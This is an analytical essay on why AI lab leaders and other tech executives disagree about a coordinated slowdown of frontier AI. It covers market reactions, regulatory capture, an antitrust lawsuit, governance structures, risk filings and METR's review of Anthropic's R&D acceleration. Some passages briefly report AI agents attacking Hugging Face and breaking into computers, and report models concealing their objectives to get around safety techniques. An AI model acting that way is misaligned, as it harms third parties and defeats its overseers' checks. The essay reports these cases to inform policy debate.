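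All of these are reasonable guesses, but we made them after we knew Zuckerberg's answer. Musk's lab, xAI, has also been trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and his companies also have other sources of income, yet he supported Amodei. Being behind can't explain both why Musk wants a slowdown and why Zuckerberg doesn't.

### Why nobody can easily say what a lab would gain

Labs need new models to keep their customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing and attributed partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Cheaper alternatives are also close behind. The software company Vercel told Nolan's newsletter that open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through its service for connecting to AI models. If the best models did not improve for a year, more customers might decide that a cheaper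 one was good enough.

Training new models is expensive, and much of the spending only keeps a lab level with its competitors. Suppose two labs each spend $20 billion on training and each get half the market. If both spent $10 billion instead, they might still split the market evenly and each be $10 billion better off. Neither can safely make the cut alone, because the other would take its customers. So a lab that cared only about profit could support a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone. A lab that feared AI might do the same, because slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful competitor.

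The saving is smaller than this example suggests, because labs have already promised to pay for a lot of computing. A slowdown would protect the leaders' position if it covered every serious competitor, but if only the leaders slowed down, the others would gain on them. When Roytburg wrote her article, the Chinese lab Z.AI had just raised another $5 billion and showed no sign of slowing.

The stock market adds pressure to go faster. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, which they would have to justify with better and better models. She also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. A lab that has raised money by promising rapid progress would have to explain a slowdown to its investors. A slowdown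 would probably cost the labs money in the short run unless nearly everyone joined it, but this is a judgement, since nobody has tried such a policy yet.

### How investors reacted on 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so American investors first traded on it on Monday 14 September. That morning the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell fell 5 to 6%, according to Roytburg. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%. Nvidia closed down 3.36%, losing $176.6 billion in market value, while the Nasdaq index fell only 0.56%, 第一财经 reported.

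The split between sellers and buyers of chips is what you would expect if Luria is right. It is also more informative than the fall itself, because investors had other reasons to sell that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, and the interest rate on ten-year American government debt had reached 5%. Such worries tend to pull most shares down together, so they don't easily explain why Nvidia fell while Microsoft rose.

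OpenAI and Anthropic have no share price. The closest substitute may be that of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors. SoftBank's shares fell by 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC. If investors had thought Amodei and Altman were about to secure a profitable lead, the shares might have gone up. But SoftBank also controls the chip designer Arm and has invested in data centres, so part of the fall may have had nothing to do with OpenAI.

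One day's prices can't show much more than this. Nvidia lost 8.32% over the five trading days that ended on Monday 14 September. It had lost about 5% before that Monday, so most of the decline came before the essay, though Coxon's resignation had already started people talking about a slowdown. In August, the shares rose 8.74% on the day Nvidia gave its sales forecast, which added $441.5 billion to its value, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September.

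Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown had begun, since no lab had announced a halt to training. By November, Nvidia's quarterly revenue was double that of a year earlier. The fall in its share price shows that investors thought Huang's company could earn less if people acted on the danger of AI, but it isn't evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

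Incentives explain Huang's position fairly well. Among the established executives, he had the most at stake and argued hardest against a slowdown. But incentives can't explain why he first took that position, because he was already comparing AI to a microwave in 2023, when hardly anyone expected a slowdown to affect Nvidia's sales.

### Is talk of danger a kind of advertising?

Critics of the labs reverse the argument, most simply by calling the labs' warnings hype. Before rejecting this idea, Alexander summarised it as the claim that if AI is smart enough to kill all humans, it must be smart enough to help with your office work. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to "gin up investor interest".

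The charge that AI labs' warnings promote their products has some basis, because a lab that warns its model could help criminals is also claiming that the model is very good. In 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and at first held back the full version because people might misuse it. The announcement got far more attention than the model alone would have, and OpenAI released the full version nine months later.

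A warning about loss of control is a much worse advertisement than a warning about misuse. A business that wants an agent to handle its accounts would see behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face as a defect. So the hype argument is more persuasive about misuse than about loss of control, the danger that worries the lab heads most.

It also implies that a lab should warn most loudly when it is selling shares. Anthropic did tell prospective investors in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but the warning was among the risk factors that companies list partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down quite a lot and made Anthropic sound as normal as possible. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear sells shares.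 Lovely had written in Obsolete two years earlier that AI companies no longer needed fear to attract investors and engineers, if they ever had.

Alexander's broader reply is that if these corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September support him. The warnings were followed by falling share prices, a lawsuit and an attack from the president, who asked why industry leaders wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". But managers can choose a plan that is bad for their company, so his reply, though strong evidence against a clever plot, is weaker evidence against a clumsy one. A warning might also help with recruitment even if it puts off customers, since some talented researchers will work only for a lab that takes the danger seriously.

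### Does extinction distract from other harms?

Critics also accuse the labs of talking about extinction to distract people from plagiarism, job losses and the water and electricity that data centres use. According to Obsolete, left-wing critics popularised this argument, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later advanced versions of it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group. These results suggest that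 warning about catastrophe would be a poor way for labs to distract the public. However, a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage, and the experiments provide little evidence about how legislators spend their time.

Meta is also an odd case for this theory. It had just agreed to one of the largest settlements over alleged harm to its users, so it had more to distract people from than Anthropic did, yet Zuckerberg complained about warnings of doom.

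The journalist Judd Legum suspected a different kind of distraction. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), he called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. That was a fair description in mid-September, when the company had committed only to embedded evaluators. His complaint is about whether the labs' actions match their words, and they could fail to match even if the labs believe everything they say.

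### Could the labs profit from the rules they ask for?

Regulatory capture is the most serious charge, because economists have good explanations of how it works. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a change that raises its own costs. Suppose a new rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit a leading company sells and $3 to its rivals' costs. The rivals raise their prices or sell less, and the market price goes up by $2. The leading company then earns $1 more on every unit. At a given level of sales, it gains whenever the price rises by more than its average cost does, even if no rival goes out of business.

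Safety rules could easily have this effect. Testing a model and filling in the forms may cost about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but all the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win support. Some places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason for the law. Bootleggers also supported it, because closing the legal shops let them quietly make money selling alcohol illegally.

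Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay and cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Ng wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including developers of open models. Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence was making AI "less transparent and more consolidated". Consistent with this, *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) found that Western frontier developers favoured a slowdown and supporters of open models were "far less keen". These critics may be right about who would gain, but some of them have interests of their own. Andreessen, for example, invests in the start-ups that would have to pay for compliance.

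The bootleggers' profits in Yandle's story aren't evidence of whether a ban on Sunday sales reduced drunkenness. The story therefore gives no reason to dismiss whoever plays the Baptist, though people often use it that way. The same person can also play both parts. Amodei could sincerely want a licensing agency and also run one of the few companies that could afford to deal with it.

Lovely observed that most heads of large technology companies dismissed or avoided talk of extinction, which also counts against this charge. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have more lawyers and money than any lab, so rules that only rich companies could meet should have suited them as well. SB 1047, California's proposed safety law of that year, also weakens the charge. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have spared most small rivals, and Google,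 OpenAI and Meta all opposed it.

Some labs might still want such rules, since companies can have different interests in the same rule. A paper on Microsoft, quoted by one of Lovely's readers, found a commercial reason for the company to like two opposing arguments. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had argued that governments shouldn't regulate open-source AI, while OpenAI, then Microsoft's close partner, had argued that models above a certain threshold shouldn't be open. When a company would benefit from either position, its commercial interest does little to explain why it chose one.

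The details of the rules a lab supports are more useful evidence of its motives. A lab that wanted to burden small competitors would ask for costly requirements that applied to everyone, while a lab worried about the most powerful models would accept requirements that fell mainly on itself and its richest rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic compete most with each other and Google, and all three could easily afford to comply. Regulatory capture makes more sense as a strategy against open models, whose developers often have less money and can't control what happens to a model after release.

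### The lawsuit over an agreement to slow down

Huang's charge that the labs want relief from existing laws has some basis on antitrust. Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

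On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay. They trace the start of the agreement to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They say slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

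They object only to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety, a view very different from Huang's.

The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since four executives who publicly say they like the same essay may simply share an opinion. But if there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 and held that an industry can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. That ruling helps explain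 why someone who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would ask for a waiver first.

Companies have also had selfish reasons to agree not to innovate. In 1969 the American government accused the country's big carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case without admitting it. If no carmaker offered cleaner cars, none had to bear the cost of making them. AI labs' customers, however, pay for the innovation that a slowdown would hold back, and they could switch to Meta or an open model. The labs also argued for a slowdown in public, whereas cartels usually keep their agreements secret.

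Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. That risk is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow and to have officials present, but it doesn't show that the labs asked for one in bad faith.

### Lying and motivated reasoning

Most of these charges assume that someone is saying things he doesn't believe, but a leader's interests can also shape what he sincerely believes. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find reasons that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer. Both sides in the AI debate can easily find such reasons. Huang can point to many technologies that engineers made safe, and Amodei can point to agents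 that broke into other people's computers.

Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong used bankers' personal home sales and purchases to tell lying from sincere error in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). Before the financial crisis, securitisation managers at banks bundled home loans into investments and sold them. Many people later believed that these managers had sold the investments knowing a crash was coming. A manager who expected house prices to collapse should have sold his own house in 2004–2006, or at least put off buying another. The researchers compared what 400 managers did with their homes with what two other groups did: stock analysts who didn't cover housing companies and lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

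On average, the managers showed no sign of having foreseen the crash. Some groups of them put more of their own money into housing at a very bad time, by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. They had a financial incentive to believe in the housing market, and they seem to have sincerely believed in it. This is evidence against deliberate deception, at least by the average manager, but it doesn't prove that pay caused the mistake, since many people without that incentive also failed to foresee the crash.

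The same method would be harder to use on AI leaders. A banker who expects a crash can sell his house and keep the money, but nobody can profit from correctly predicting human extinction. Even if Huang sold all his Nvidia shares, we would learn what he thought about the company's future sales but very little about his views on losing control of AI.

Another experiment suggests that it matters whether someone learned the arguments before or after acquiring a stake in them. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them negotiate a settlement for real money. When the students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side first seems to have changed how they interpreted the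 evidence.

Of Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang, only Amodei is known to have weighed the arguments before he had a company to protect. So it is easier to suspect motivated reasoning in Huang's and Zuckerberg's view that the danger is small than in Amodei's view that it is real. But Amodei had a lot at stake when he decided that his own lab should build the technology, and again when he decided it was time to slow down.

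## Do ownership and control explain the difference?

A chief executive who believed AI might kill everyone would have a reason to keep quiet if investors could fire him for saying so. Ordinary shareholders can't remove Amodei, Altman or Musk, whereas Huang and Nadella run companies with no controlling owner. Perhaps the lab heads warn more because doing so puts their jobs at less risk.

If ownership and control explain the difference, the leaders who are hardest to remove should warn the most about AI risk. But Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, is about as hard to remove as a chief executive can be, and he thinks there is too much talk of doom.

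### How shareholders could affect what a leader says

A company's board selects and oversees its chief executive, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and shareholders normally elect the board. An executive whose remarks cost shareholders money could therefore lose his job, though shareholders who dislike a company's direction more often sell their shares.

Directors and senior executives in America also owe their company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. These duties are unlikely to stop a chief executive from telling the public that his product is dangerous, because courts rarely overrule a business decision that informed executives made in good faith. He could argue that honesty protects the company's reputation.

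Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, companies that must weigh a stated public purpose against their owners' profits. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue directors for getting that balance wrong, so people harmed by the company's AI can't bring such a suit unless they own shares. This legal form lets leaders put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

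Securities law covers anything a listed company's leaders say that could mislead investors, including in interviews and on social media. In 2018 Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Sincere opinions carry much less legal risk, so Huang's estimate of a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 would be hard to challenge unless someone could show that he didn't believe it or had left out facts that undermined it.

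Companies have to be more careful in their annual filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) notes that false or incomplete filings can lead to fines, lawsuits and even criminal charges. Investors usually sue after a share price falls, and look for reassuring statements that turned out to be wrong, so a company that warned them is easier to defend. Securities law therefore gives a listed company a reason to put more warnings in its filings, but it doesn't give the chief executive a reason to repeat them on television.

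### Who can remove whom

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. In October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the American public. The filing sets out five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each. The holders of those two shares decide who runs the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one class of Anthropic's shares and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four trustees currently serve, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety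 body. If he is right, the trustees probably aren't the reason Amodei warns people about AI.

The seven co-founders hold the other share through a company they own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

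So Amodei has less power than Zuckerberg. He shares the founders' vote with six other people, and directors chosen by the trust could dismiss him. But he is safe from public shareholders, who "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the company's filing.

The trust's power also has limits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, which gave a large enough majority of stockholders a check on the trustees. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees get their own class of stock, which gives them votes on a few matters but no money.

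A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask to change the agreement if the terms made its shares hard to sell at a good price.

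OpenAI's experience also shows that a board's power to fire a chief executive can be weaker than it looks. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. Some of those directors cared a great deal about AI safety, and they answered to no shareholders. Their oversight clearly hadn't made Altman sound worried, since he was saying that same month that he didn't expect AI to wipe people out.

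Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, while no single shareholder controls Microsoft or Nvidia. Nvidia's directors have the power to replace Jensen Huang, but it is hard to imagine them firing a founder of the world's most valuable company for speaking pessimistically about AI in an interview.

| Leader | Who could remove him | View of a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
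| Zuckerberg | Nobody without his votes | Against |
| Musk, at SpaceX | Nobody without his votes | For |
| Amodei | A board on which the trust elects the majority | For |
| Altman | A board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints | For |
| Hassabis | Alphabet's management, and ultimately Page and Brin | For the general direction |
| Nadella | A board that scattered shareholders elect | Welcomes pacing, with conditions |
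| Huang | A board that scattered shareholders elect | Against |

### Does freedom from shareholders produce warnings?

The table seems at first to support the theory. Ordinary shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei or Altman, and three of the four support a slowdown. Shareholders could in principle remove Huang and Nadella, neither of whom has endorsed a slowdown without conditions.

But those three supporters all run AI labs, so the table mostly repeats the difference we are trying to explain. Comparing leaders whose companies have similar ownership is more useful, because ownership can't explain their disagreements. Musk and Zuckerberg both control their companies, but they disagree about the danger. Huang and Nadella both answer to scattered shareholders, but Nadella welcomed much of what Huang dismissed.

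Founder control is also too common to explain much. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Companies usually set up their stock this way so that a small group, often the founders, can keep most of the votes. Very few of those founders have asked the government to slow down their industry.

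The timing doesn't support the theory either. Anthropic created the founders' voting share only when it listed in November, two months after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. He presumably knew the share was coming, and the trust already stood between him and investors, but the share can't have given him the courage to write the essay.

A defender of the theory could reply that control only frees leaders to say what they already think, without making them more worried. On this view, Zuckerberg uses that freedom to express optimism. That fits his record, since he already controlled Facebook when he rejected the warnings in 2014.

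If this weaker version is right, leaders who control their companies will change their message less often, because they have less need to please anyone. Musk's and Zuckerberg's assessments of the danger have been steadier than Altman's, but Nadella's have also been fairly steady, and he doesn't control Microsoft. The weaker version also no longer explains why the leaders disagree. At most, it helps us judge whose words to take at face value. Zuckerberg's optimism is probably sincere, but we can infer little from Jassy's silence.

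Even a leader whom nobody can fire has to satisfy other people, such as customers, and founders' votes don't protect a company from losing a customer like the federal government. Nolan reported that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

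### Votes, wealth and promises to give it away

Control protects a leader's job, but he can still lose money. Zuckerberg's votes come from shares that are also very valuable, so anything that hurts Meta costs him money. Anthropic's founders have separated control from financial interest, since their voting share has no financial value.

Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At Anthropic's IPO price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion, and a founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left. The founders could give away up to 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

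The pledges make it a little less likely that the founders' views on AI come from greed. But $4 billion is still a lot of money, and someone who plans to give away the other $16 billion may want the share price to rise so there is more to give. Such pledges also evidently don't separate leaders who fear AI from leaders who don't, since Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives.

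### The big companies own part of the labs

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). At the listing price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if converted into shares.

Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation, slightly more than the foundation that controls OpenAI. Both percentages have probably fallen since, as OpenAI has raised more money. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion in November to a $26 billion sale of Anthropic's non-voting stock. Microsoft also joined that sale.

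These stakes make Amazon more exposed to frontier AI than its sales suggest. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $16 billion on paper, roughly what its cloud arm was earning in a year from AI. Jassy therefore has reason to avoid both attacking Amodei and helping him slow the industry down. Silence would suit him, but Nadella spoke up despite having similar reasons to stay silent.

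Huang's case is stranger because, two months after he accused the lab heads of ulterior motives, Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. He may think that Amodei's warnings are wrong but harmless to the business. Anthropic also needs an enormous number of chips, so Nvidia can profit from its growth whatever Huang thinks of Amodei.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but the two companies can put pressure on it in other ways. Customers who bought Anthropic's models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses what it pays for. It warned investors that these suppliers might put their own need for computing power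 first. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

There is no public sign that Amazon or Google has used this power to quieten Amodei. He relied on both companies when he published his September essay, and each later kept or increased its stake.

### What companies admit in writing

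Interviews show what a leader chooses to say in public, while formal documents show what a company's managers and lawyers are willing to sign. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined such documents from 200 of the world's most valuable listed companies, the largest 100 and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

The researchers gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, mostly in January and February 2026. They searched these for passages about AI and used a language model to judge whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 risks. People then checked every classification. A company got credit for recognising that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it took no action.

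This is a low standard, yet 32 of the largest 100 companies did not meet it for any risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 would also fail. They found no correlation between how severe 272 experts judged a risk to be and how often companies mentioned it.

Thirteen of the largest 100 companies, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a slowdown.

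These results suggest that established companies rarely put the lab heads' fears in writing, but they can't show that lab heads are more candid. The researchers chose companies by stock market value, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had listed. The sample included only 13 developers, so one more company mentioning misalignment would have raised the figure from 15% to 23%. The documents also predate the argument over a slowdown.

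Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied a narrower kind of document on a much larger scale, searching more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies had filed with the SEC. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. But the average company devoted only 2.7 sentences to the subject in 2024. In a sample that the researchers read closely, companies wrote most often about legal trouble and competition.

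That is roughly what the rules ask for, because the risk section exists to tell investors what might hurt the company. A firm that fears lawsuits over AI will write about lawsuits. Human extinction would also hurt shareholders, but the threat of lawsuits gives a company little reason to disclose that risk, since no one would survive to sue. Earlier research also found that companies under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators demanded more disclosure. A company's silence about misalignment is therefore weak evidence that its chief executive doesn't believe in the risk.

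### Anthropic's warning to investors

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Length alone proves little, however. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, at 50,400.

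The content is more revealing. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned of AI systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure whether they were aligned as a result. It also said AI could concentrate power and wealth, a risk that none of the 100 largest companies had acknowledged. It told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

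Some of this difference comes from the type of document, because a company selling shares for the first time faces especially strict liability for what it leaves out. Anthropic also sells little except AI, while a misaligned model is a smaller part of Amazon's risk. But legal caution doesn't fully explain the difference, since the developers in the MIT study also had lawyers and most of them didn't mention misalignment.

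Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger and noted that it mentions extinction only briefly. He also read it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei had told the public in September that this process might move too fast for anyone to control. Both statements can be true, but the emphasis was very different for investors than for the public.

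### Life as a listed company

Going public might make a lab head more cautious even if shareholders can't outvote him. Anthropic could find it harder to keep employees if its share price drops, because they can now see what their shares are worth every day. Its suppliers will also expect payment no matter who controls the board, and the company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

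OpenAI seems to expect to lose some freedom by going public. When it filed its own confidential paperwork in June, it said it might wait to list because some of its plans, which it didn't specify, were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

Listing can also lead a company to disclose information it could have withheld if it were private. A week after its first filing, Anthropic added a warning that it might soon meet its own definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI.

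Going public has not so far stopped Musk or Amodei from speaking out about AI risk. SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Musk backed Amodei's essay three months later. Amodei wrote that essay while Anthropic was preparing to list. Eleven days after the company's shares began trading, he published his outline of a law to slow the industry down.

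Eleven days is too short to settle much, especially as the shares rose on their first day. Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027, will be a better test. If the company's models are more capable by then but its warnings about losing control of them are vaguer, shareholders may be influencing what it says even without casting a vote.

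## Do lab leaders know things that other executives do not?

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. He had used an unreleased version of Claude. Mills (2026) recalled in *AI employees sound alarm* that an unreleased OpenAI model had already helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. People inside these labs therefore knew what AI could do before Huang or Zuckerberg could read about it. Perhaps the lab heads have also seen private evidence that AI is dangerous, and Huang would sound more like them if he had seen it too.

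### What a lab can keep private

A lab's staff can use a new model months before customers do, and with far more computing power. They see how it behaves in safety tests, including the ones it fails. They can also measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Amodei wanted a slowdown partly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

Anthropic relied on this kind of evidence in a February 2026 risk report without publishing all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the company's own AI research tests, its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that Anthropic published only in summary. METR is a Berkeley non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of frontier models.

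The labs do make some information public, including reports on incidents in which their models did things that nobody had asked for. Outsiders can also draw conclusions from the figures that labs publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). But he had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic could check and he couldn't. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

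### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October that year, Anthropic gave a small METR team a much closer look, letting it study internal data and interview about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the data covered scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing and employee surveys. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

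Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate applied to "well specified tasks", which a computer can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

METR's main published measurement was an index that combines many ability tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's possible explanations for the lower figure were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that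 competitors tune their models more closely to the tests.

The team was confident that extra computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. AI still couldn't by itself do the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

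This is fairly good evidence for the information explanation, because the visitors changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30% this year. The scores of internal models make it untenable to claim that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

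But METR changed its mind about how fast AI is progressing, and people who agree about that can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Huang could accept every number in METR's assessment and still expect engineers to keep AI safe. Faster progress gives engineers less time to do that, but benchmark scores don't show how much time they need.

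METR's staff also study the dangers of AI for a living, and Amodei's September essay had named METR as a suitable evaluator, so it was not a typical sceptic. The evidence for the information explanation would be stronger if engineers from Nvidia spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and came back worried.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

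That is a sensible reason for secrecy, since competitors could copy whatever was speeding up Anthropic's research. But the secrecy also means that other executives can't check the evidence METR found most persuasive, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

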